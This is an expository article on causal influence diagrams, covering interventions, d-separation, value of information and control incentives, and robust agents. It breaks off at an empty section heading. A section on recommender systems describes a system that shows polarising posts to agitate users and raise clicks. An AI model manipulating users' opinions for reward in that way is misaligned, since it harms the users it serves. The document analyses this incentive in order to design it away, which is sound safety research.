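# Causal influence diagrams and the robustness of agents' decisions

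## What is a causal influence diagram, and when is a decision robust?

A causal influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Each node is a variable, and an arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. Some variables are choices an agent makes, some measure how well things turn out for that agent, and the rest describe its environment. The agent can be a person, a firm or a machine-learning system.

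*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) explains how to use a causal influence diagram to work out which variables an agent has reason to observe, respond to or control. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from the agent's behaviour instead. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that keeps deciding well across a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Both lines of work use the same definitions, and a small medical example can illustrate nearly all of them.

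Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. Write Y = 1 for a patient who has it and Y = 0 for one who does not. The disease usually causes a symptom, X. Of the patients with the disease, 90% show the symptom (X = 1), and so do 10% of those without it. An agent, such as a doctor or a diagnostic program, sees whether a patient has the symptom but not whether they have the disease, then decides whether to treat them. Treatment always works and incurs a loss of 0.3 whether or not the patient is ill, on a scale where leaving the disease untreated incurs a loss of 1.

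### Graphs and causal Bayesian networks

A *directed acyclic graph* is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a *parent* of B. If a path of one or more arrows leads from A to B, A is an *ancestor* of B and B is a *descendant* of A. The graph for the disease Y and its symptom X is Y → X.

A *Bayesian network* adds numbers to such a graph. Each variable has a table with its probabilities given the values of its parents, and the probability of any complete combination of values is the product of the matching entries:

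P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. In the clinic, the probability that a patient has both disease and symptom is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Disease without symptom has probability 0.05, symptom without disease 0.05, and neither 0.45.

Nothing so far is causal, because a network with the arrow reversed, X → Y, gives the same four numbers if half of the patients have the symptom, 90% of those have the disease, and 10% of the others do. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) shows this more generally. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all represent only that A and C are independent once B is known, so the direction of an arrow in a purely probabilistic graph has no meaning of its own. Dawid compares the arrows to construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house.

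What makes a network causal is that it also gives the right answers about interventions. An *intervention* is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. A *hard intervention*, written do(X = x), fixes the value outright. A *causal Bayesian network* is a Bayesian network from which anyone can compute the result of every such intervention with the *truncated factorisation* formula. In words: take the product of the tables, strike out the table of each variable that the intervention fixes, and give probability zero to any combination of values that contradicts the intervention. In symbols, for a set of variables **X** fixed at the values **x**:

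P(v | do(**x**)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over the variables outside **X**, if v agrees with **x**, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose something in the clinic's air causes the symptom in everyone, so do(X = 1) holds. The formula removes the table for X and keeps the table for Y, so the probability of disease is 0.5. Before the intervention, a patient with the symptom had the disease with probability 0.9. If the causal arrow ran from X to Y instead, that probability would still be 0.9 after the intervention. The two networks therefore give the same probabilities for everything an observer could record in the clinic without intervening, but different predictions about the effects of an intervention.

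The formula depends on the substantial assumption that each variable's *mechanism* (the table or function that determines it from its direct causes) stays the same whether its parents' values arose naturally or were set from outside. Dawid regards this as a very strong property that modellers need to justify case by case, and worries that people assume it without noticing. Dawid recommends drawing each possible intervention as a separate node, with an "idle" setting for the undisturbed system, so that a reader can tell a causal graph from a probabilistic one.

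### Soft, local and mixed interventions

Many real changes are *soft interventions*, which replace a variable's table with a different one rather than fixing the variable at one value. For example, a new strain of the disease might produce the symptom in 60% of cases instead of 90%. The new table may use different parents, as long as this creates no cycle.

Soft interventions create a difficulty for anyone who wants to learn the graph, because describing one can require knowing the graph already. A new rule that makes Y depend on X is impossible if Y causes X, since the two arrows would form a loop. Richens and Everitt therefore base their theorems on a narrower class that makes sense whatever the graph looks like. A *local intervention* applies a function f to the value that a variable would otherwise have taken, without reference to any other variable in the model. The new probability of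 a value is the sum of the old probabilities of all the values that f sends to it:

P(vᵢ | paᵢ; σ) = ∑ P(vᵢ′ | paᵢ), taken over the values vᵢ′ with f(vᵢ′) = vᵢ

where σ is the label of the intervention. Hard interventions are the special case in which f is constant. Other examples are adding a fixed amount to a quantity, as when someone moves an object to a different place in an image, and swapping the two values of a yes-or-no variable. If the clinic's intake form had its two symptom boxes printed the wrong way round, the recorded X would be 1 for only 10% of patients with the disease and for 90% of those without it.

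A *mixture of interventions* carries out one of several interventions at random, the i-th with probability pᵢ. The resulting distribution is the average of the distributions under each intervention, weighted by these probabilities. For example, half of the clinic's patients might have taken a painkiller that hides the symptom completely. The symptom then shows in 45% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. Defining a mixture doesn't require knowledge of the graph either, and the modeller can use one to vary a disturbance by degrees instead of switching it on or off.

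### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) matches to seeing, doing and imagining. *Association* questions are about what an observation implies about something else, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. *Intervention* questions are about what would happen if someone acted. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what actually happened.

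The first two levels can lead to opposite decisions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors choose between two treatments, and a patient's age affects both the doctor's choice and the chance of recovery. Ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctors give treatment 0 to everyone above 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below some lower threshold, say 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, while 25% of those who received treatment 1 did. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment 1 would cure only 20%. A program that learned from the records alone, without knowing the patients' ages, would pick the worse treatment.

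Counterfactuals require a *structural causal model*, not just a causal Bayesian network. In a structural causal model, each variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of each other and contain all the randomness, so a modeller can hold the circumstances of one case fixed while changing one thing about it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in an introduction written for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain how to evaluate a counterfactual using the example of a lawn. The sprinkler is on whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler is on. Someone sees green grass and a running sprinkler, and asks whether the grass would still be green if the sprinkler had been off. The first step, *abduction*, is to revise beliefs about the background in light of what happened. Since the sprinkler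 is on, it did not rain. The second step is to intervene to turn the sprinkler off while keeping the weather the same. The third is to predict the outcome in the altered model, where there is neither rain nor sprinkler, so the grass is not green.

The answer was easy there because the functions were given. Usually they are not, and Dawid shows that we cannot determine them from data, because many structural models produce exactly the same probabilities under every intervention but give different answers to counterfactual questions. In the clinic example, let the noise behind the symptom be a number E drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one model, the symptom appears in ill patients when E is below 0.9 and in healthy patients when E is below 0.1. A second model has the same rule for ill patients, but healthy patients show the symptom when E is above 0.9. In both models, 90% of ill patients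 and 10% of healthy patients have the symptom. Suppose an ill patient has the symptom, and we want to know the probability that it would have been absent without the disease. E must be below 0.9 for this patient. In the first model, the symptom would have been absent if E is between 0.1 and 0.9, which has probability 8/9. In the second, it would certainly have been absent. From the probabilities alone, we can conclude only that the answer is between 8/9 and 1.

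How far we can rely on a result depends partly on the causal model it assumes. Some of the incentive concepts defined by Everitt and colleagues refer to counterfactuals, so they require a structural causal model. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns only interventions, the second level of the causal hierarchy, so it requires only a causal Bayesian network.

### How influence diagrams became causal

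According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. Decision trees, the standard tool at the time, were impractical because they need a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events, and the region had too many possible scenarios. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a paper from around 1980 reprinted in the journal *Decision Analysis*, presented the diagram as a formal description that computers could process and people with no technical background could understand.

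In these early diagrams, an arrow between two uncertain quantities meant that knowing one might change what the analyst believed about the other. According to *Appendix B* of a handbook on decision analysis, Howard later came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence" for this reason. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; a 1994 conference paper posted online in 2013) adds that decision analysts had avoided causal notions largely because nobody had given them a precise definition of causality.

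Heckerman and Shachter used a bet on a fair coin to show that an ordinary influence diagram can miss a causal effect. If the analyst leaves the coin out of the diagram, the chance of winning is one half whether the gambler bets on heads or tails, so the bet and the win are independent and the diagram's rules do not require an arrow between them. But for any given toss, changing the bet changes whether the gambler wins. A diagram can also suggest an effect that does not exist. In an example about smoking and diet, leaving out a person's genotype makes it necessary to include a path of arrows from smoking to cardiovascular health, even though only diet affects cardiovascular health in that example.

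To fix the first problem, Heckerman and Shachter required that once a variable's parents have taken their values, the variable has the same value whatever the decision maker chooses. They called a diagram that meets this condition a causal influence diagram. They defined causes relative to a set of available decisions, so a person's genotype has a cause only if the decision maker could choose gene therapy. Their later paper, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, described a stricter "canonical form" that can also be used to answer counterfactual questions.

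The version now in use combines this tradition with Pearl's. Everitt and colleagues credit the basic idea to a 2002 paper by Dawid, who took a structural causal model and left each decision variable without a function until an agent selects one. They call the result a structural causal influence model and require every arrow in the diagram to reflect the causal structure of the environment. Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people choose well, whereas Everitt and colleagues use them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave after training has optimised it for some objective.

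### Decisions, policies and regret

A causal influence diagram has three types of variable. *Chance variables* describe the environment, *decision variables* are set by the agent, and *utility variables* are numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises. By convention, these are drawn as circles, squares and diamonds respectively. Arrows into a decision, called *information links* and often drawn with dashes, show what the agent knows when it chooses. In the clinic, Y and X are chance variables, the choice of treatment D is the decision, and the utility U is minus the cost. The arrows are Y → X, X → D, Y → U and D → U. There is no arrow from Y to D because the agent cannot see the disease. There is no arrow from D to X or Y because treatment comes too late to change whether the patient arrived ill or with the symptom. Tasks like this, in which the decision affects utility only directly,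 are called *unmediated*.

Unlike the other variables, the decision has no probability table. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, explains why with the example of a person deciding whether to take two aspirin for a headache. The choice is up to that person, so it makes no sense to include a probability for it in the model. The person needs the distribution of how long the headache will last with the aspirin, the distribution without it, and a way to compare the two.

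The rule that fills the gap is the agent's *policy*, written π(d | pa_D), which gives the probability of each decision d for each possible observation. Once the policy is in place the diagram becomes an ordinary causal Bayesian network, and the *expected utility* of the policy, E^π[U], is the average of U in that network. A policy π* is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. The *regret* of a policy is how far it falls short:

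δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U]

We can find the best policy in the clinic by considering each observation separately. A patient with the symptom has the disease with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so the expected cost is 0.9 without treatment and 0.3 with it. A patient without the symptom has the disease with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 0.1 without treatment and 0.3 with it. The agent should therefore treat only if X = 1. Half of the patients have the symptom, so the expected cost of this policy is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

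| Policy | Expected cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only if X = 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always treat | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Never treat | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Treat only if X = 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

There are no other policies apart from random mixtures of these four, and a mixture cannot do better than the best of its ingredients.

### Robust decisions

These figures apply only if the clinic stays as it is. A *distributional shift* is a change in the probabilities that govern the environment. Richens and Everitt model it as an intervention, or a mixture of interventions, on the chance variables. They acknowledge that some changes are not naturally described this way, such as the appearance of new variables or a change in which cases get into the data. They also exclude changes in the utility function, so the agent's goal stays fixed while its environment varies.

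Now suppose every patient has taken the painkiller that hides the symptom, which amounts to do(X = 0). An agent that sticks to its old policy treats nobody, and its expected loss rises to 0.5. The symptom is no longer informative, so each patient has the disease with probability 0.5, and the best policy is to treat everyone, with an expected loss of 0.3. The old policy, which was optimal before the shift, now has a regret of 0.2.

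A decision rule is *robust*, relative to a bound and a set of shifts, if its regret stays at or below the bound under every shift in the set. Treating everyone gives a loss of 0.3 whatever happens to the disease or the symptom, and since no policy can have a loss below zero, its regret never exceeds 0.3. With a bound of 0.3, this policy is therefore robust to every shift considered here. With a bound of 0.1, it is not robust if the set includes a shift that eradicates the disease, because treating nobody would then give a loss of zero.

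It also matters whether the agent can change its policy. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on a policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards. A single policy kept through every shift has to be a compromise. A *robust agent*, as Richens and Everitt define it, has an easier task in one respect, because it learns which shift has occurred and can change its policy, but it has to keep its regret within the bound for each shift separately. They represent such an agent by a *policy oracle*, a function that takes a description of a shift and returns a policy. In the clinic, an oracle with zero regret would return "treat everyone" for the painkiller and "treat only if X = 0" for the misprinted form.

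## What does a diagram show about an agent's incentives?

An analyst who has the clinic's diagram but none of its probabilities or costs can still find out which variables the best policy might depend on and which ones the agent might gain by changing, but cannot work out the best policy itself. Everitt and colleagues developed this kind of analysis for diagrams with a single decision. They study four properties a variable can have and give a test for each that uses only the arrows.

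| Property of a variable | Meaning | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it saw the variable before deciding | The variable is a requisite observation once an arrow from it to the decision is in place |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision | A directed path leads from the variable to the decision in the minimal reduction |
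| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could also choose how the variable gets its value | A directed path leads from the variable to a utility in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of the variable | A directed path leads from the decision through the variable to a utility |

The definitions of "requisite" and "minimal reduction" depend on a method for telling from a graph when one variable can carry information about another.

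### d-separation

Information can pass along a path against the arrows as well as with them. For example, a symptom is evidence of the disease that caused it. Whether it does depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along the path and on what the agent already knows. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, knowing B makes A and C independent. In a *collider*, A → B ← C, A and C are independent until the agent learns B or something that B affects.

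*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a burglar alarm that a small earthquake can also set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated. But if the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary a less likely explanation, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. The same is true if the owner hasn't heard the alarm but has had a call from the security company that monitors it.

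A set of variables Z *blocks* a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between A and C, it *d-separates* them, written A ⊥ C | Z, and they are independent given Z whatever numbers the modeller puts in the tables. If any path stays open, A and C are *d-connected*, and some choice of numbers makes them dependent given Z. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that almost every choice does.

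### Which observations the agent can ignore

An observation is *material* if the agent would do worse without it. Write V*(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve in a model M, and let M with X ↛ D be the same model without the arrow from X to the decision D. Then X is material if

V*(M with X ↛ D) < V*(M)

The symptom in the clinic is material. The best policy that uses it has an expected cost of 0.2, and the best policy that ignores it, which is to treat everyone, has an expected cost of 0.3. Observing the symptom is therefore worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

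Whether an observation is material depends on the numbers as well as the arrows. If treatment cost 0.95 instead of 0.3, the best policy would be to treat nobody, because even a patient with the symptom has only a 0.9 probability of having the disease. The symptom would then be immaterial, although the diagram would be the same. The diagram shows only whether an observation could be material.

That is the purpose of the next definition. An observation X is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect:

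X ⊥ U^D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here Pa_D is the set of observations, U^D is the set of utility variables that descend from D, and the backslash means "except". Any other observation is *requisite*. In the clinic, the path X ← Y → U is a fork. The agent can't observe the middle variable, the disease, so the path is open and the symptom is requisite. If a laboratory test revealed the disease, the agent would know Y, which would block the path and make the symptom nonrequisite.

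Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It cannot measure the person's physical activity, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. Suppose it also receives an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone. The estimate is correlated with physical activity, but it is nonrequisite because it adds no information beyond the step count.

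The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is what remains after deleting the arrow into the decision from every nonrequisite observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can do just as well without these arrows. We can change any optimal policy so that it always acts as if the nonrequisite observations had certain fixed values. Once we know the decision and the requisite observations, the nonrequisite ones carry no further information about the utility, so the choice that was best for the fixed values is just as good for the real ones.

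The graphical test can safely be used to delete several arrows at once, even though it checks each observation on the assumption that the agent still has the others. If X₁ is d-separated from the utility given X₂ and the rest, and X₂ is d-separated from it given X₁ and the rest, then the rest alone d-separates both of them from the utility. If a doctor received two copies of the same laboratory report, either copy would be dispensable, but not both. The test keeps both, because each is d-connected to the utility through the thing they report on.

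### What it means to admit an incentive

Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one structural causal influence model with that graph has the incentive.

Carey explains the two standards for judging a graphical test. A test is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is *complete* if, whenever it doesn't rule out an incentive, some model with that graph has it. A test that meets both standards rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. All four tests in the table are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision.

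A negative result is therefore much stronger than a positive one. If the graph is correct and does not admit an incentive, no choice of probabilities or costs can create it. But a system may still lack an incentive that its graph admits, as the clinic with the expensive treatment does. The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. And since all four definitions refer to optimal policies, a badly trained system might fail to act on an incentive that its task creates.

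### Value of information

Value of information extends materiality to variables that the agent doesn't observe. A variable X *has value of information* if it is material once an arrow from X to the decision is added to the model. X must not be a descendant of the decision, since the added arrow would then create a cycle.

The disease, Y, has value of information in the clinic. An agent that could see Y would treat exactly the patients who were ill, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. An agent that sees only the symptom can achieve 0.2, so seeing the disease as well would be worth 0.05.

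A diagram admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite when the diagram includes the arrow X → D. The test is sound because some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation. Completeness is harder to prove. If X is d-connected to the utility, some model makes them dependent, but an observation can be dependent on the utility without being useful. For example, a fixed registration fee that differs between patients would affect the clinic's costs, but knowing it would not help anyone decide whom to treat. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof from 1999 overlooked this distinction. They prove completeness by constructing, for any graph that passes the test, a model in which the agent needs the observation.

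The simplest such model is a coin toss. Let the coin S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the agent choose D = +1 or −1, and let the utility be S × D. An agent that sees the coin can copy it and get a utility of 1 every time, while an agent that doesn't see it gets 0 on average.

If the path from the observation to the utility contains a collider, the model needs two coins. The agent sees the first coin, S₀, and the product S₀ × S₁, which reveals only whether the coins match. The utility is S₁ × D. Neither observation alone gives any information about S₁, but their product is S₁. Without S₀, the best expected utility falls from 1 to 0. Each further collider adds another coin and another product, and the remaining variables on the path copy the value before them.

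### Response incentives and the grade predictor

A variable can influence an optimal decision without being something the agent sees. A policy *responds* to X if there is some intervention do(X = x), and some setting ε of the noise terms, for which the decision changes:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where D_x is the decision that the policy would have made under the intervention. There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to X. The noise is the same on both sides, so this is a counterfactual comparison.

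The agent in the clinic has a response incentive on the disease as well as the symptom. Its only optimal policy is to treat patients who have the symptom. Some ill patients would not have had the symptom without the disease, and in that case the agent would not have treated them.

A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from X to the decision in the minimal reduction. If there is no such path, some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations. Intervening on X cannot affect these observations, so that policy does not respond to X. If there is a path, Everitt and colleagues adapt the model with the coins. They place X on the path to the observation of S₀, so that the agent sees X × S₀, and let X normally equal 1. Setting X to 0 makes this observation 0 regardless of S₀, so the resulting decisions are unrelated to S₁. An optimal policy always matches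 S₁ when X is 1, so the intervention must change some of its decisions.

The main example of this concept is a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program receives each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical group, race affects which high school applicants attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and education determines their grades at university. Gender has no effect on grades. The program's utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

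Gender is a nonrequisite observation, since no open path connects it to accuracy. High school is requisite, because it carries information about education and therefore about the grade. The minimal reduction therefore keeps the arrow from high school to the prediction and drops the one from gender. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the program and race is not.

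This has a direct connection to *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute, such as race, if changing a person's race would not change the probability of any decision about them. The calculation takes into account everything the program observed about the actual person. In symbols, for every decision d, every set of observations pa_D that can occur together with the attribute value a, and every alternative value a′:

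P^π(D_a′ = d | pa_D, a) = P^π(D = d | pa_D, a)

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. If there is none, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may not be. For example, a program could use gender to choose between two predictions with the same expected accuracy.

The university could remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the program, which would leave no path from race to the prediction. The predictions might become less accurate, however, and race would acquire value of information. Race adds no information about the grade when the program has the applicant's high school, but it does when the high school is withheld. The program would then have a reason to use any other correlate of race it found among its inputs. Checking for value of information can reveal this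 danger in advance.

Some people would dispute that the original design was unfair. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) mentions the criticism that counterfactual fairness condemns too many decisions, because an attribute can affect a decision by an acceptable route. Its example is a program that predicts car accidents from people's addresses. Race may affect where people live, but one might argue that an address is still a reasonable basis for the prediction. The diagram shows the route, but people have to judge whether it is acceptable.

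### Value of control

The remaining two concepts concern variables that an agent might want to change. A variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing X's mechanism as well as its own policy:

max over π of E^π[U] < max over π and g of E^π[U_g]

where g is a new function for X that takes the same inputs as the old one, and U_g is the utility when g is in force.

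Control over the disease would be worth 0.2 in the clinic, since the agent could prevent all illness and reduce its expected loss to zero. Control over the symptom would be worth 0.05. Symptoms do no harm in this example, but the agent could make them appear in all ill patients and no healthy ones. It would then know exactly whom to treat, and its expected loss would fall to 0.15.

A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility. If there is no such path, changing X's mechanism cannot affect the utility of a policy that uses only requisite observations, and one of these policies is always optimal. Everitt and colleagues prove the other direction in two cases. If the path avoids the decision, they set X to 0 and have every later variable on the path copy it, so an agent that could set X to 1 would gain 1. If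 the path goes through the decision, they reuse the coin example with X normally equal to 0. The agent's observation is blank unless X is 1, so setting X to 1 raises the best expected utility from 0 to 1.

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues used the term "intervention incentive" for positive value of control and "observation incentive" for positive value of information. The next year, Carey and colleagues pointed out that this overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring that about. A pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair has an observation incentive on the altitude. These agents would benefit from controlling or knowing these things, but that doesn't affect what they do. Similarly, the agent in the clinic would gain by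 preventing the disease but has no way to do so.

The 2020 paper therefore introduced response incentives, which require an actual route from the variable to the decision, and control incentives, which require an actual route from the decision to the variable. The 2021 paper renamed control incentives *instrumental control incentives* but kept the names value of information and value of control from decision analysis.

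### Instrumental control incentives

We need to isolate the part of a decision's effect that passes through one variable to define an instrumental control incentive. This requires a *nested counterfactual*, in which the outcome of one hypothetical becomes the input to another. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects students' test results directly, and indirectly by changing how many of them attend. We can isolate the indirect effect by considering the test results that would occur if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

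We write U_{X_d} for the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. To calculate it for one setting of the noise, we first find the value x that X would take under do(D = d). We then go back to the policy's own decision, with the same noise, set X to x, and find the utility.

There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a set of observations pa_D that can occur and an alternative decision d such that

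E^π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E^π*[U | pa_D]

This is the version in the 2020 paper. The 2021 definition has the same inequality but leaves the choice of d implicit.

An example with invented numbers shows how the definition works. A recommender system chooses between neutral and polarising posts, and its utility is the number of clicks. A calm user clicks on 5 neutral posts or 4 polarising ones. Polarising posts make the user agitated, and an agitated user clicks 3 more times on posts of either kind. The optimal policy is therefore to show polarising posts, which earn 4 + 3 = 7 clicks, compared with 5 for neutral posts. If the system still showed polarising posts but the user had the state of mind that neutral posts would have produced, the number of clicks would fall to 4. Because 4 differs from 7, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind.

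Suppose instead that every user, whatever their mood, clicks on 6 posts if shown polarising ones and 5 if shown neutral ones. The system still shows polarising posts and still agitates the user. But the user's state of mind doesn't affect the clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it, and the agitation is a side effect.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d equals X, or X cannot affect any utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U. If there is such a path, suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 and every variable on the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but replacing X with the value it would have had under the decision 0 gives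 a utility of 0.

The clinic's diagram has no such path through X or Y, because the task is unmediated.

Carey compares instrumental control incentives with an account of intention developed by other researchers. Under that account, an agent intends to influence a variable if it would have no reason to prefer its chosen policy were the effect on that variable guaranteed anyway. In the first version of the recommender example, showing neutral posts to a user who was already agitated would earn 5 + 3 = 8 clicks, more than the 7 the system actually gets. By this definition, the system therefore shows polarising posts in order to agitate the user. The definitions of intention and instrumental control incentives differ, but Carey shows that the same graphical test works for both.

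### Recommending content without manipulating the user

Everitt and colleagues apply these ideas to a fuller model of a recommender system. The system chooses which posts to show using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions. Both the posts and the later opinions affect the number of clicks, which is the system's utility. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

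Every variable except the decision admits positive value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot affect. Only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions. For example, the system might stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

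The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the utility, so the instrumental control incentive on them disappears. The incentive on predicted clicks remains, which gives the system a reason to choose posts that the user would like.

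The change works only if the predictions are about the original user. A prediction model trained on long sessions would learn to include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, and the incentive would return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were the only one on offer. Carey and colleagues warn that if the system has an incentive to control a proxy, a variable that moves together with the user's opinions, it may behave as if it had an incentive to control the opinions.

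In his 2024 thesis, Carey proposes instead rewarding the clicks that the chosen posts would get from a user who had been shown only inert posts, which don't change opinions. Nobody can observe this counterfactual reward directly, because real users click according to the opinions they actually have. Estimating it therefore requires further assumptions. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over many interactions.

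Neither change to the objective stops the system from altering the user's opinions as a side effect. Carey defines an *impact incentive* as one where every optimal policy can move a variable more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy would leave it. The graphical test requires only that the decision affects both the variable and some utility; the variable and the utility need not lie on the same path. The redesigned recommender meets this condition, so its diagram still allows for an impact incentive on the user's later opinions.

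### Why the arrows have to be causal

An influence diagram whose arrows represent only probabilities can show just one of the four concepts, value of information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a decision D that affects X, which in turn affects the utility U. Suppose X and U always equal D. A diagram with the arrows D → X and D → U then gives the same probabilities under every policy as the true diagram, D → X → U. The incorrect diagram even counts as causal in Heckerman and Shachter's older sense, because everything D affects is a descendant of D. But it has no path from X to U, so an analyst using it would conclude that the agent had no reason to control X. Reversing an arrow between two chance variables can similarly hide a response incentive.

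### When one agent makes several decisions

A diagram with one decision can represent a program that makes a single prediction, or the choice of an entire policy before an agent starts to act. Many agents make a series of decisions, and the analysis becomes harder when each decision depends on the others.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, solved this problem for value of information in a large class of diagrams. A diagram is *soluble* if the decisions can be put in an order such that the agent can choose each one optimally without knowing which rules it followed for the earlier ones. To test for this, add to each decision Dᵢ a new parent Πᵢ that stands for its decision rule. The diagram is soluble if, for some order and for every i, the decision Dᵢ and its observations d-separate the earlier rules from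 all the utilities that Dᵢ can affect. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition. So does an agent that forgets only things that no longer matter.

For these diagrams, the analyst removes the nonrequisite arrows one at a time and repeats the test after each removal, because removing one arrow can make another nonrequisite. The order of removal does not affect the final result. An observed chance variable X has positive value of information for a decision in at least one model with the graph if and only if the arrow from X to the decision remains at the end. Earlier researchers had proved that the test is sound, and van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is complete.

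The proof for one decision does not carry over directly to two decisions. Suppose the agent makes a first decision D and then a second decision D′, and sees a random bit X both times. The agent earns a point if D′ matches X. It can ignore X the first time, look at it the second time, and still earn the point. D therefore doesn't need to copy X and pass it on to D′, so X has no value for D in this model.

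To give X value for D, van Merwijk and colleagues add a second task. Two random bits are hidden, and D determines which one the agent sees before D′. At D′, the agent names one of the two positions and states the bit in that position. It earns one point if the bit is correct and another if the position matches X. It can be sure of the first point only if it names the position it was shown. To be sure of both, it must see X at D and choose to be shown the position that matches X. For diagrams with more decisions, the full proof gives each decision on the relevant paths a similar task, working backwards from the last decision.

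The theorem excludes the value of remembering a past decision, because the test can give the wrong answer in that case. Suppose a decision D affects the utility directly and is visible at a later decision D′. The test counts D as requisite for D′, but the agent can settle on the best value of D in advance and then has no need to observe it at D′.

The theorem also covers only value of information. The other concepts raise a prior difficulty, because whether an agent has an incentive at one decision can depend on its policy at another. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens at 9-9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial, but if it sets the first dial to 8, nothing it does with the second matters. Carey distinguishes incentives that exist under all optimal policies, under some optimal policy, under all policies, and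 under at least one policy. If the single-decision test finds no incentive of a given kind when every other decision is treated as a chance variable, there is none in any of these four senses.

### When the agent forgets

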